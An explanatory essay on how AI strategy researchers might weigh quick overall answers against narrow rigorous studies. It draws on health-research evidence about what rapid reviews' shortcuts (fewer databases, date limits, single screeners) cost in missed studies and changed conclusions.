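# Quick Overall Answers or Narrow Rigorous Studies in AI Strategy Research

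## Two kinds of research and two kinds of review

AI strategy research is the study of large questions whose answers determine which actions on artificial intelligence (AI) are worth taking, such as when very capable AI will arrive and which policies would help. The field is small and has no settled name. 80,000 Hours, in its careers guide *Macrostrategy research*, uses "macrostrategy" for a somewhat wider field and guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated work on its AI side.

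These researchers produce two main kinds of result. An overall answer, often called "all-things-considered" in the field, is a researcher's best guess at a whole question after weighing every consideration they know of. An example is a report that ends with a probability that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, will exist by a given year. A narrow rigorous study settles one limited question by a method that other people can check for errors. OpenAI's papers on scaling laws are an example. The company's researchers trained language models of many sizes and measured how prediction error fell as they added computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Another laboratory can train its own models and see whether the curves match.

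Policymakers, funders and safety teams want both kinds of result, usually sooner than anyone can supply them, so researchers have to decide how to split their time. Health researchers face a related choice and have measured some of its drawbacks. They can write a systematic review, in which they find and judge all the studies on one question by a method they set in advance, or a rapid review of the same kind of question, in which they shorten or skip some of the steps. Researchers have done both for some questions, so the results can be compared to see how often the rapid review went wrong.

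### A consultation that closes in January

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invited comments on a questionnaire. From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require certain organisations to assess how their use of a high-risk AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before that use begins. Once the Commission has settled the questionnaire, these organisations will have to use it and report the results to the authority that supervises the market. The comment period lasts sixty days, until 15 January 2027, which is an ordinary length. The survey in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) ran from 23 July to 23 September.

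Suppose a digital-rights group wants to respond and has one researcher free until the deadline. The researcher could spend a few weeks on an overall answer to whether the questionnaire will protect anyone. That means weighing how candidly organisations will describe their own systems, whether the authorities have enough staff to read the filings, what AI systems will be doing by the end of 2027, and much else. The result might be a 30 per cent chance that the assessments change what organisations do, with a list of the amendments most likely to raise that figure. The group could submit this on time, and it would bear directly on the Commission's decision. But nobody could check the estimate, and a second researcher might put the chance at 60 per cent.

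Or the researcher could ask twenty people to fill in the draft for the same AI system and count how often they gave the same answer to each question. This too would fit before the deadline, and a sceptic could repeat it. The group would learn which questions are ambiguous. It would learn almost nothing about whether the exercise is worth having. (The Commission is arranging a practical trial of its own, for which it asked organisations to volunteer by 4 December. Participants will apply the draft to one of their own systems.)

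Some existing literature might also help. It examines whether impact assessments in other fields, such as privacy or the environment, changed what organisations did. Summarising it properly would take a systematic review.

### How reviewers work, and what they shorten

Reviewers begin by defining the question. In health, they usually split it into four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparator (what the other group gets) and the outcome. A review might ask whether text-message reminders, compared with no reminder, raise flu vaccination among people over 65. The reviewers then write a protocol, a plan for which studies to include and how to handle them. Many put it on a public register so that readers can see whether the plan changed later. Rapid reviewers also do this, but they narrow the scope. *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit, 2026), a tutorial based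 on guidance from the health-review network Cochrane, recommends no more than seven primary outcomes, including at least one for benefit and one for harm.

For a full review, the team then searches several databases of published studies, follows up reference lists, looks for unpublished reports and may write to authors for missing results. Rapid reviewers often search fewer databases and limit the search by date or language. According to *Paper 2* (King, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), only about half of published rapid reviews check reference lists or unpublished reports, and hardly any of the teams contact authors.

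A search returns many irrelevant records that someone has to screen out. The usual standard for a full review is that two people separately read every title and abstract, then the full text of the remaining records, and settle their disagreements. King and colleagues report that one person does each stage alone in up to 40 per cent of rapid reviews. As a compromise, Garritty and colleagues suggest that two people screen a portion of the records, such as a fifth, and one person screens the rest if the two agreed closely enough.

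Two screeners who each reject 95 per cent of the records at random would agree on about 90 per cent of them by chance. Reviewers therefore use Cohen's kappa, a score that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The tutorial's threshold is 0.80. To reach it, two screeners who each reject 95 per cent of the records would have to agree on about 98 per cent. Garritty and colleagues add that kappa has known limitations and that reviewers should interpret it in light of the number of relevant studies.

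The reviewers copy out who took part in each remaining study, what they received and what happened to them, a step called data extraction. In a rapid review, one person commonly does this and a second checks all or a sample of the work; King and colleagues regard a random tenth as a reasonable minimum. The team also judges each study's quality, or "risk of bias", by checking, for instance, whether people were randomly assigned to get the reminder and whether those who measured the outcome knew who had received it. Garritty and colleagues consider this step essential even under time pressure, though they allow one person to make the judgements and another to verify them.

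Last, the reviewers put the results together. If the studies are similar enough, they can pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Most rapid reviewers instead describe the results in words. Either way, reviewers can then rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how confident a reader can be in the finding. They usually use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Certainty is separate from the size of the effect, so a review can report a large benefit with low certainty.

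Systematic reviews registered on PROSPERO, a public register of protocols, take 67 weeks on average from registration to publication, according to earlier work cited in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019). A team that registered its protocol on the day the Commission's consultation opened, and worked at that pace, would publish at the end of February 2028. By then the consultation would have been closed for more than a year, and organisations would have been under the new duty for almost three months. Rapid reviews generally take one to four months according to King and colleagues, or from weeks up to six months according to Garritty and colleagues, so a quick one could meet the January deadline.

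These numbers probably make the gap look a little larger than it is, because they are measured to different endpoints. The 67 weeks run until publication, so for a journal article they include peer review and editing. Rapid reviewers give their report to whoever requested it and seldom publish it in a journal.

### What the pooled number means

Much of the evidence on rapid reviews is reported as changes in odds ratios. Suppose 20 of 100 people who got a reminder skipped their flu vaccine, compared with 50 of 100 who got no reminder. The odds of skipping are 20 to 80, or 0.25, with a reminder and 50 to 50, or 1, without one. The odds ratio is therefore 0.25 divided by 1, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of risks, but the ratio of risks here would be 20 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.4.

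Chance alone could produce some gap between the groups, so statisticians put a 95 per cent confidence interval around the result, roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For these 200 people it runs from about 0.13 to 0.47. Because the range leaves out 1, the result is statistically significant. If the trial had only ten people in each group, with two skipping in one and five in the other, the odds ratio would still be 0.25, but the interval would run from 0.03 to 1.8. The result would no longer be significant, even though the reminder worked just as well. A pooled result can lose significance in the same way when reviewers miss some of the studies.

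In a meta-analysis each study counts according to how precise it is. One common method gives study *i* a weight *w* equal to one divided by its variance, a measure of how far chance may have moved the result, and averages the logarithms of the odds ratios:

log(pooled odds ratio) = Σ *wᵢ* · log(odds ratio*ᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*

By this rule, the trial with 100 people a side counts ten times as much as the one with ten. Missing a small study may therefore hardly change the answer, but missing the largest can change it a lot, and there are often few other studies to rely on. When Marshall and colleagues recalculated the main result of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, the median meta-analysis had four studies in it.

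Search sensitivity is the share of all relevant studies that a search and screening process finds. The same 2,512 reviews contained 16,088 studies, and PubMed, a free database of medical literature, held 88.6 per cent of them, so searching only PubMed would have given a sensitivity of at most 88.6 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because Marshall and colleagues checked only whether each study was in the database and assumed that a searcher would find it there. The total also includes only the studies that the original reviewers found, which may not be all that exist.

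### Speed, coverage and rigour

Speed, coverage and rigour are separate properties, so a quick study isn't necessarily broad or loose. Speed is the time from question to answer, coverage is how much of the question the answer deals with, and rigour is how far the method lets other people find the mistakes. The twenty-person test of the Commission's questionnaire would be fast and fairly rigorous, with very little coverage. A review with high search sensitivity can also have little coverage. A reviewer could find every study ever done on text-message reminders and still not know whether a health ministry should spend its money on reminders or on home visits.

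Overall answers are not always quick. One set of reports on AI timelines, the question of when transformative AI will arrive, runs to about 355,000 words, or nearly 1,200 pages, and would take about 24 hours to read at an ordinary speed. 80,000 Hours suggests that newcomers try out the field by spending 10 or 20 hours on a research question, and warns them not to expect groundbreaking insights. The time spent on narrow work also varies. The policy researcher Saif Khan spent about two years on some eight papers about the supply chain for computer chips before the case for a particular set of policies became clear.

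| Time spent | One limited question | The whole question |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to a few months | A rapid review of one treatment | A 10- to 20-hour trial project on a strategy question |
| A year or more | A full systematic review; Khan's papers on the chip supply chain | The 355,000-word set of reports on AI timelines |

In a long report, authors have room to set out each step, so a critic can challenge one estimate and see how the conclusion changes. The final probability is still not a measurement, because it depends on the authors' judgment about how much each consideration counts.

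### Where the comparison with health stops

In health, a rapid review addresses the same question as a slow one but shortens the process. A strategist who gives an overall answer instead of doing a narrow study changes the question, for example from whether two people fill in a form the same way to whether the form will protect anyone.

Rapid reviewers do alter their questions, which blurs the contrast. King and colleagues say that narrowing the scope is the most common way to finish on time, whereas seeking an overall answer widens it. Garritty and colleagues recommend rapid reviews only for focused questions and otherwise advise a full review. They acknowledge rapid "big picture" reviews of how much evidence exists on a topic, but these provide much less than an overall answer. The health comparisons therefore stay within the left-hand column of the table, while the choice in AI strategy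 is often diagonal, between a fast answer to everything and a slow answer to one part. No comparison of rapid and full reviews measures that choice directly.

Reviews also depend on existing studies. Four studies is a small base for a meta-analysis, but nobody has run even one trial of the arrival of transformative AI. 80,000 Hours concedes that these questions have little historical precedent and that many of the systems under discussion do not exist yet, which makes conclusions hard to check against reality. Without a body of studies, reviewers cannot calculate search sensitivity or pool results. The health evidence applies best to the parts of a strategy question that have a literature, such as the record of impact assessments in other fields. Even there, a literature search cannot settle how much a privacy assessment resembles one for AI, so somebody has to judge that.

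Health researchers can also quantify the errors in a rapid review by comparing it with a full review, which they generally count as right when the two disagree. This convention measures agreement with a more thorough process, which is not quite the same as truth. AI strategists have no fuller version to compare an overall answer with. A forecast of when something happens will eventually be tested, but a judgement about which policy would have worked best may never be, since only one of the policies gets tried.

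## What each shortcut in a rapid review costs

Most shortcuts in a rapid review save time at the risk of missing relevant studies. The harm depends on what those studies would have added to the pooled result. In this invented example, four trials test the same treatment, and an odds ratio below 1 (a negative log odds ratio) means the treatment helped.

| Trial | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight | Share of total weight |
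|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 41% |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 16.0 | 27% |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.35 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 11.1 | 18% |

Each weight is 1 divided by the variance, which is the standard error squared. The weighted average is a log odds ratio of −0.26, or an odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 0.99. The interval barely excludes 1, but a reviewer would report a statistically significant benefit.

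Now suppose a hurried search misses trial 3, which is the least precise of the four but had the most favourable result. The pooled odds ratio rises to 0.81, a shift of about 5 per cent, and the interval now runs from 0.62 to 1.06, so the benefit is no longer significant. If the search had missed trial 2 instead, the odds ratio would have been 0.72 (0.54 to 0.97), and the treatment would have looked better than it does with all four trials.

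### Withholding studies from finished reviews

Marshall and colleagues did the same with real data. For each of their 2,512 Cochrane reviews, they pooled all the studies of the main outcome, then repeated the calculation ten times, each time leaving out the studies that one shortcut would have missed. They treated a change of less than 5 per cent in the odds ratio as unimportant and one of 30 per cent or more as large. The table gives the percentage of reviews affected by eight of the ten shortcuts.

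| Shortcut | Odds ratio moved by less than 5% | By 5% to 30% | By 30% or more | No studies left | Significant result became non-significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search PubMed only | 81 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Last 20 years only | 71 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Last 10 years only | 39 | 17 | 14 | 29 | 6 |
| Last 5 years only | 19 | 16 | 15 | 48 | 8 |
| Leave out trials under 50 people | 68 | 15 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
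| Leave out trials under 100 people | 46 | 18 | 11 | 25 | 5 |
| Leave out trials under 200 people | 28 | 16 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Largest trial only | 34 | 30 | 34 | 0 | 14 |

The five-year limit lost the most data, leaving 48.2 per cent of the reviews with no studies. (The paper's abstract gives an upper limit of 44.7 per cent, but in the full results that figure is for leaving out trials with fewer than 200 people.) A team that finds no studies can at least see the problem and search again. Complete reversals, in which a significant benefit became a significant harm or the other way round, happened only five times in 25,120 recalculations.

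Marshall and colleagues also checked whether the shortcuts push results in one direction. They looked at reviews that compared a treatment with a placebo, usual care or nothing, and included only the results that changed. The average shift ranged from 1.6 per cent in the treatment's favour to 4.5 per cent against it, depending on the shortcut. They concluded that there was no evidence of systematic bias, although two of the ten averages differed significantly from zero. This should reassure an agency that commissions hundreds of rapid reviews more than someone who relies on a single one, because errors would roughly cancel out across many reviews. When the shortcut was to use only the largest trial, the average shift was 3.3 per cent but the standard deviation was 76 per cent, so individual results moved a long way in both directions.

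The full reviews are also an imperfect standard for judging shortcuts. The original reviewers had doubts about the randomisation method in 65 per cent of the studies missing from PubMed, compared with 49 per cent of those in it. If a shortcut mostly drops weak studies, its answer may sometimes be better than the full review's.

### Searching fewer databases

A team that searches only PubMed writes one search strategy, has no duplicate records to remove and reads fewer abstracts. Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which librarians needed five hours on average, and as many as 75, to adapt a strategy for additional databases.

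Of the ten shortcuts, searching only PubMed affected results the least. In 19 per cent of the reviews, it changed the odds ratio by at least 5 per cent or left nothing to pool. In about 10 per cent, it changed the odds ratio by at least 20 per cent or left nothing to pool. Marshall and colleagues think this may be tolerable when a synthesis is urgent or money is short, but not for national guidelines or drug licensing.

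A real search would do worse, since it misses some of the relevant articles in the database. Marshall and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE, the main component of PubMed, held 92.3 per cent of the relevant articles, while the reviewers' search strategies found only 72.6 per cent. Coverage also varies by field. In *Supplementary databases increased literature search coverage beyond PubMed and Embase*, an analysis of reviews from four specialty groups, PubMed and the biomedical database Embase together held 71.5 per cent of the publications.

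In *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018) picked 60 Cochrane reviews at random and repeated each review's search in 14 abbreviated forms, for a total of 840 searches. Each form used some combination of MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL (Cochrane's register of controlled trials), with or without a check of reference lists. When a shorter search missed studies, they recalculated the review's results without them and asked its original authors whether their conclusions would change.

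### What counts as a changed answer

The researchers set the possible replies in advance in their protocol, *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* (2016). An author who would change the conclusion could choose one of four replies: the same conclusion, worded less definitely; no conclusion; the opposite conclusion with a hedge; or the opposite conclusion without a hedge.

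If all four count as changes, searching only Embase changed 27 per cent of the conclusions (95 per cent interval 16 to 40), and the most thorough short search, which covered all three databases and the reference lists, changed 8 per cent (3 to 18). If only reversals count, searches that combined one database with another or with reference lists changed 2 per cent (0 to 9), which is one review in the sample of 60.

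Based on a survey of decision-makers, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues decided that a short search should change no more than 10 per cent of conclusions. All 14 short searches failed this test when a loss of certainty counted as a change, since even the best had a confidence interval reaching 18 per cent. The combined searches passed when only reversals counted. They are therefore suitable only for readers who can accept "may reduce deaths" in place of "reduces deaths".

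Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2022) broke down the outcomes for the same 60 reviews further in *Searching two or more databases decreased the risk of missing relevant studies*. Depending on the search, two to eight reviews kept their conclusion with less certainty, three to seven no longer allowed a conclusion, and one to three had their conclusion reversed. The searches had found 20 to 54 per cent of the relevant references where no conclusion was possible, and 52 to 79 per cent where the conclusion reversed. A search can therefore find most of the relevant references and still lead to a reversed conclusion, the worst kind of error, depending on which studies it misses.

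An earlier paper from the same project, *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020), measured effect sizes instead of conclusions. It used the 47 reviews that had a suitable yes-or-no outcome. At least half of the odds ratios stayed the same under almost every short search, and three-quarters changed by a factor of 1.07 or less. One reason is that the missing trials tended to be small. Searching Embase alone missed 14 per cent of the trials in the median review but only 4 per cent of the participants.

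Yet Ewald and colleagues also report that 6 to 13 per cent of the results either pointed the opposite way or could no longer be calculated. A result counts as pointing the opposite way even if its odds ratio only moves from 0.98 to 1.02. None of the flipped results was statistically significant, so they would have given an author little reason to reverse a conclusion, which helps explain why only 2 per cent of conclusions were reversed.

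In the four-trial example, how much losing trial 3 matters depends on which of these definitions you use. The odds ratio changes slightly, the result is no longer significant, and the direction of the effect stays the same. The author might well write "may help" instead of "helps", which would change the conclusion too.

One review in the effect-size study looked at how many patients withdrew because of side effects. Two of the five trials were unpublished data from the manufacturer, and together they carried 82.5 per cent of the weight. None of the short searches found these two trials, and missing them changed the odds ratio by a factor of up to 2.39.

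Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues chose only reviews whose authors had reached a conclusion, so they could not detect cases where a quick search produces a firm answer but the full evidence supports none. Marshall and colleagues found that a non-significant result became significant in 0.6 to 3 per cent of their reviews, depending on the shortcut, which suggests that this error is uncommon.

### Limiting the search by date

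A date limit cuts the number of abstracts to read. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid evidence synthesis approach for limits on the search date*, repeated the searches for 219 Cochrane reviews and found that a 20-year limit removed a median of 23 per cent of the records. A three-year limit removed 78 per cent.

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* cites estimates that one person takes 0.9 minutes to screen an abstract, 7 minutes to check a full text and 53 minutes to extract the data from a study. At those rates, for a hypothetical search that returns 2,000 records, the 20-year limit would save about 14 hours with two people screening.

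Xu and colleagues also recalculated about 29,000 meta-analyses. With a ten-year limit, 61 per cent of the results stayed within 5 per cent of the original, compared with 39 per cent in the study by Marshall and colleagues. With a 20-year limit, more than 80 per cent did, and Xu and colleagues recommend that limit as the best compromise for anyone who can accept a change of 5 to 10 per cent.

They attribute the difference to having left out every meta-analysis with fewer than five studies. Their method of counting probably contributed too. They counted back from the newest study in each meta-analysis, so at least one study always remained, whereas Marshall and colleagues counted back from the date of the search and often had none left. A real team does not know when the newest relevant study appeared, so it has to count back from the search date, as Marshall and colleagues did.

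Even on the more favourable figures, a ten-year date limit changed the direction of the effect in 7 per cent of cases, and a three-year limit did so in 18 per cent. Haby, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *What are the best methods for rapid reviews of the research evidence?*, drew together 87 earlier reviews and studies of such shortcuts. They advise against date limits unless the team knows that no relevant study could be older. A review of a new drug would meet this condition, but a date limit would save little work because there are few older records to exclude.

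### Leaving out small trials, or all but the largest

A minimum sample size is easy to apply when the abstract states how many people took part. Otherwise, someone has to open the full text. The rule saves time later because there are fewer papers to read and fewer studies to extract data from.

The median trial in the Cochrane reviews had 101 participants, so requiring at least 100 removed almost half of the studies and left a quarter of the reviews with none. A respectable argument for a minimum is that small trials can exaggerate benefits. Marshall and colleagues cite an analysis of 93 meta-analyses in which trials with fewer than 50 people exaggerated the benefit by almost 50 per cent compared with trials of 1,000 or more. Their own results partly fit this. Leaving out trials under 200 people made treatments look 4.4 per cent less effective on average, one of the two statistically significant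 shifts. But only 18 per cent of the meta-analyses contained a trial with 1,000 people, so for most questions the alternative to small trials is medium-sized ones.

Keeping only the largest trial is the extreme version, and it seems to save too little time to justify how much it can change the result. Someone still has to read every abstract to find the largest trial. The median meta-analysis had four studies, so the team avoids checking and extracting three, which saves about six hours when two people do both jobs. But the odds ratio changed by 30 per cent or more in 34 per cent of the reviews.

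In the invented example, trial 1 alone gives an odds ratio of 0.67 (0.45 to 0.99), compared with 0.77 for all four trials. It has the most weight of the four, but the other three contain 59 per cent of the information. The largest trial is a better guide to whether there is an effect than to the size of that effect, since it agreed with the full meta-analysis on statistical significance in 81 per cent of the reviews.

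### One screener in place of two

Marshall and colleagues could simulate only shortcuts that a computer can apply as a rule. They could not test having one person screen abstracts alone, because its effect depends on human mistakes, and they did not test including only studies in English.

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues tested single screening in a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). They recruited 280 volunteers from 60 countries through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform, and gave each a training exercise and 100 abstracts to judge. The abstracts came from two published reviews, one on a drug and one on a public health topic, so the researchers knew which abstracts were relevant. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions, about 12 for each abstract.

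In the trial, a single screener missed 13.4 per cent of the relevant studies and a pair missed 2.5 per cent. Pairs do better because two people seldom overlook the same study. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 1.8 per cent of the studies (13.4 per cent of 13.4 per cent), which is close to the trial's result. Pairs also let through 31 per cent of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 21 per cent for one person.

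Suppose 40 of the 2,000 records in the invented search are relevant. One screener would miss about five of them, and a pair would miss one. The second person would spend 30 hours on the abstracts. The pair would also let through about 200 more irrelevant papers than one screener would, and these would take one reader another 24 hours to check. Adding a second screener therefore takes more time than any other safeguard considered so far. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that working alone cuts screening time by about 60 per cent.

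Professional reviewers may do better than volunteers. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers 23 cases in which one of nine reviewers screened alone. The median share of missed studies was 5 per cent, with a range of 0 to 58. Experienced reviewers missed a median of 3 per cent and less experienced ones 13 per cent. For seven cases, researchers also recalculated the meta-analysis without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three, all screened by the same less experienced reviewer, who had missed 11 of 19 studies in one review.

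Waffenschmidt and colleagues conclude that one screener is acceptable in a rapid review if that person is experienced. Haby and colleagues advise against single screening and found no evidence that experts screen better than other people. The case for experience looks thin because it rests on a comparison of six people with three, which the researchers added after seeing the results. There is better evidence that individual screeners vary, which is a reason to test a screener on a sample before trusting them with the rest. A narrow question also helps. Of the three reviews that the weak screener worked on, the one with the most precisely defined question had the fewest misses.

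A study missed at this stage may still be found later. In a later study, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, the same group noted that screeners can learn of a missing study through other channels during a project. Reference lists are one such channel. Affengruber and colleagues describe an orthopaedic review in which the team wrongly rejected 11 of 134 relevant publications, even with two screeners, because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. The reference lists of the included studies led to all 11. This is a single case, and Affengruber and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

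### Language limits and data extraction

Limiting a review to studies in English seems to do little harm. Haby and colleagues rate the effect on results as minimal for most questions, though they found no measurements of how much time it saves. They also accept leaving out unpublished studies if the team gives a reason and warns that the review may overstate the benefit. The review with the two unpublished trials shows why that warning is needed.

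For data extraction, they advise against one person working alone but accept one person extracting and a second checking. This advice rests on a single trial, in which checked extraction produced slightly more errors than two independent extractions but similar pooled results. Checked extraction saved 53 minutes per study, which is modest for a review of four studies but considerable for one of 40.

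### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments changed only one step of the review, but rapid reviewers usually take several shortcuts together. If a MEDLINE search finds 72.6 per cent of the relevant articles and a single screener keeps 86.6 per cent of those, the team ends up with 63 per cent of all relevant articles. With two screeners, it would have 71 per cent.

The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the two steps tend to lose the same studies. Ewald's team found that 30 per cent of the references that were in the databases but missed by the searches had no abstract, compared with 11 per cent of those the searches found. A screener would have struggled with many of the missed references anyway. Xu and colleagues suggest loosening one limit whenever a team adds another, for example by going back 15 years instead of ten if it searches fewer databases. Haby and colleagues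 would keep at least two databases and one further source, such as reference lists. The further source matters more when only one person screens.

It is also unclear how much of a rapid review's speed comes from these shortcuts. In the invented search, dropping the second screener, the older records, the extra databases and all but the largest trial would save roughly 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person. The shortcuts would save more in a bigger search, but full reviews take more than a year on average. Marshall and colleagues say the cause of the faster turnaround is still an open question. Rapid reviews tend to have narrower questions, and they may also have experienced teams and firm deadlines. Any of these could save time without missing any studies.

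## How often a full review overturned the quick one

Researchers tested individual shortcuts by taking something out of a finished review. A more direct test is to compare the conclusions of two teams that answered the same question, one quickly and one in full. The two usually agreed, and the full review very seldom reached the opposite conclusion. But researchers have compared only about a hundred pairs, and most of these were pairs of judgements by a health service or an insurer about whether to pay for a treatment, which depend on more than the evidence.

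### Pairs of finished reviews

A 2018 collection contains 16 pairs of rapid and systematic reviews, covering nine topics and taken from six earlier studies. Both reviews in a pair had to address the same question, with searches done within 24 months of each other. The rapid reviewers took more of the usual shortcuts, consulted fewer experts and included fewer studies.

The rapid and systematic reviews reached similar conclusions, with two exceptions. In one, the systematic review did not include a key study, so the difference was not due to a flaw in the rapid review. In the other, two rapid reviews did not highlight an association with early death that the systematic review had identified. This was a serious omission, but not a reversal. If those two rapid reviews count as separate pairs, the rapid review fell short in 2 of 16 pairs, or about 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from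 3 to 36 per cent.

Cameron, Watt and colleagues (2007) compared seven or eight rapid reviews (later summaries give different counts) with full reviews on four topics: drug-releasing stents, lung volume reduction surgery, liver transplants from living donors and hip resurfacing. Haby, Chapman and colleagues (2016), in *What are the best methodologies for rapid reviews of the research evidence*, report that the rapid and full reviews did not contradict each other on any essential conclusion. Their contents differed more. According to *Expediting systematic reviews*, the full reviews were more likely to report clinical outcomes, economic factors and social issues, and gave more detailed recommendations. Tricco, Antony and colleagues (2015), in *A scoping review of rapid review methods*, point out that Cameron's team did not assess the quality of the full reviews, which may also have involved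 shortcuts.

A more extreme case is one of nine comparisons that Abou-Setta, Jeyaraman and colleagues (2016) collected in *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*. One rapid review team found only 3 of the 44 trials in the matching systematic review, yet came to the same main conclusion. The two reviews differed, however, in the associations and confounding factors they identified, which a doctor might need when deciding who should get a treatment. Three trials would also normally leave much more uncertainty than 44, but nobody checked in any of the nine comparisons whether the rapid and full reviewers had equally strong evidence for their conclusions.

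### The potato-peel dressing

The most frequently cited disagreement is about whether potato peel helps burns to heal. *Medicinal use of potato-derived products* (2010), a two-page article by the rapid reviewers, describes it. The reviewers had found three trials and concluded that sterile potato-peel dressings promote healing better than gauze alone, although they saw no evidence of an antibacterial effect. They thought the dressings might be the best available in poor countries. At about the same time, another team published a systematic review of all medicinal uses of potatoes, including for indigestion and weight loss. It covered five trials, only one of them on burns, and advised against using potato peel for burns.

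Two of the rapid review's three trials do not appear in the systematic review. Abou-Setta and colleagues put the overlap between the reviews at 15 per cent, which probably means one shared trial out of seven. But most of the other trials were not about burns, and among the burn trials alone, the overlap was one in three.

This is a poor example of a full review overturning a quick one, because the rapid reviewers had more of the relevant evidence. They may still have been wrong. According to Tricco and colleagues, they took one month, used a single screener and did not assess the trials' risk of bias. Haby and colleagues consider the case of limited value because the systematic review gives little detail about its methods.

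They argue that a good rapid review is likely to be closer to the truth than a poor systematic review, which matters when full reviews are used as the standard. In their experience, Cochrane reviews score 10 or 11 out of 11 on AMSTAR, a checklist for judging reviews. When they applied it to five systematic reviews about rapid reviewing, four scored 2 and the other scored 4. Some of the points are for clear reporting, so a low score does not always mean careless work, but calling a review "systematic" does not ensure that it is good.

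### Quick and slow decisions about funding

The Scottish Medicines Consortium advises Scotland's health service on new drugs after a rapid, early review, while the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises England and Wales after a later, more extensive one. Cairns (2006), in *Providing guidance to the NHS*, compared their guidance on the same medicines. Abou-Setta and colleagues report that the two bodies reached similar conclusions on 20 of 21 drugs. Cairns found that the main difference was timing and described their work as largely complementary.

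The two bodies later agreed less often. Leonard, Brooks-Rooney and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent does advice from the Scottish Medicines Consortium (SMC) agree*, looked at the 19 drugs that NICE assessed individually in 2010. The two bodies made the same recommendation for 13 of them (68 per cent). NICE recommended 12 and the Scottish body recommended 8. With those totals, they would have agreed on about 48 per cent by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.39.

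Most of these disagreements were about value for money. In five of the six, NICE recommended the drug and the Scottish body rejected it because the manufacturer's economic case was not robust enough. The Scottish body also had doubts about the clinical data for one of the five. NICE rejected the sixth drug on cost-effectiveness grounds. More thorough work on whether a drug helps patients would not necessarily settle whether it is worth the price.

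*NICE guidance*, a comparison of the two bodies, attributes part of NICE's delay to transparency measures and wide consultation, so not all of the extra time went into a deeper review. It also finds that they recommended similar proportions of drugs. This is weaker than agreement on individual drugs, because two bodies could each approve half of all drugs without approving any of the same ones.

Warren (2007) compared NICE's verdicts on 39 medical procedures with those of the insurer BUPA, which used a rapid appraisal method. They agreed on 35, or 90 per cent. Trip Database's *rapid versus systematic reviews part 2* (2012) suggests that the other four differed because BUPA usually published earlier, used different categories and sometimes made a different judgement. For vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into a fractured bone of the spine, BUPA's verdict was "trial only", while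 NICE called the evidence adequate but added caveats. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two organisations labelled their verdicts.

Corabian and Harstall (2002) compared six short assessments, called technotes, with the peer-reviewed publications that followed. The conclusions differed in one case, where the technote called the treatment experimental and the larger study found it safe and effective. This is probably the closest to a clean reversal among all these comparisons, but Trip Database found no explanation for it. The agreement in the other five cases is weaker evidence that quick assessments are reliable if the same people worked on both versions, because authors may be reluctant to contradict themselves.

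Where the direction of a disagreement is known, the quicker assessors were usually more cautious. They rejected five drugs that NICE recommended, wanted more trials of vertebroplasty and labelled a treatment that later proved safe as experimental. Mistakes like these delay useful treatments, but a later review can correct them. The rapid reviews that failed to highlight early deaths made a rarer mistake, which could harm patients before anyone noticed it.

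### Nine rapid reviews against three Cochrane reviews

Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, planned their comparison in advance. They chose three Cochrane reviews that were still in progress, so that the rapid reviewers could not know which studies would be included. The first examined whether the drug nivolumab helps adults with Hodgkin's lymphoma, and the second whether men with advanced prostate cancer should start hormone-suppressing treatment early or later. The third examined how unconditional cash transfers, which people receive without having to do anything in return, affect health and the use of health services in low- and middle-income countries.

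Three people worked separately on each question, producing nine rapid reviews in total. An information specialist ran a simple search of PubMed, then used its "similar articles" function to retrieve the first 20 results for each of two or three studies the Cochrane team already knew about. Each reviewer screened the results alone and checked the reference lists of the studies they included. The researchers then recalculated the Cochrane results using only the studies each reviewer had found, and asked the Cochrane authors whether their conclusions would change.

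| | Hodgkin's lymphoma | Prostate cancer | Cash transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in the Cochrane review | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| Found by the short search | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Added from reference lists | 0 | 0 | 3 to 4 |
| Wrongly rejected by the screener | 0 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Left in the rapid review | 3 | 4 to 6 | 8 to 10 |
| Median hours of screening and checking | 2.1 | 6.5 | 22.6 |
| Effect on the conclusion | None | Less certain in all three | Less certain in one, no conclusion possible in two |

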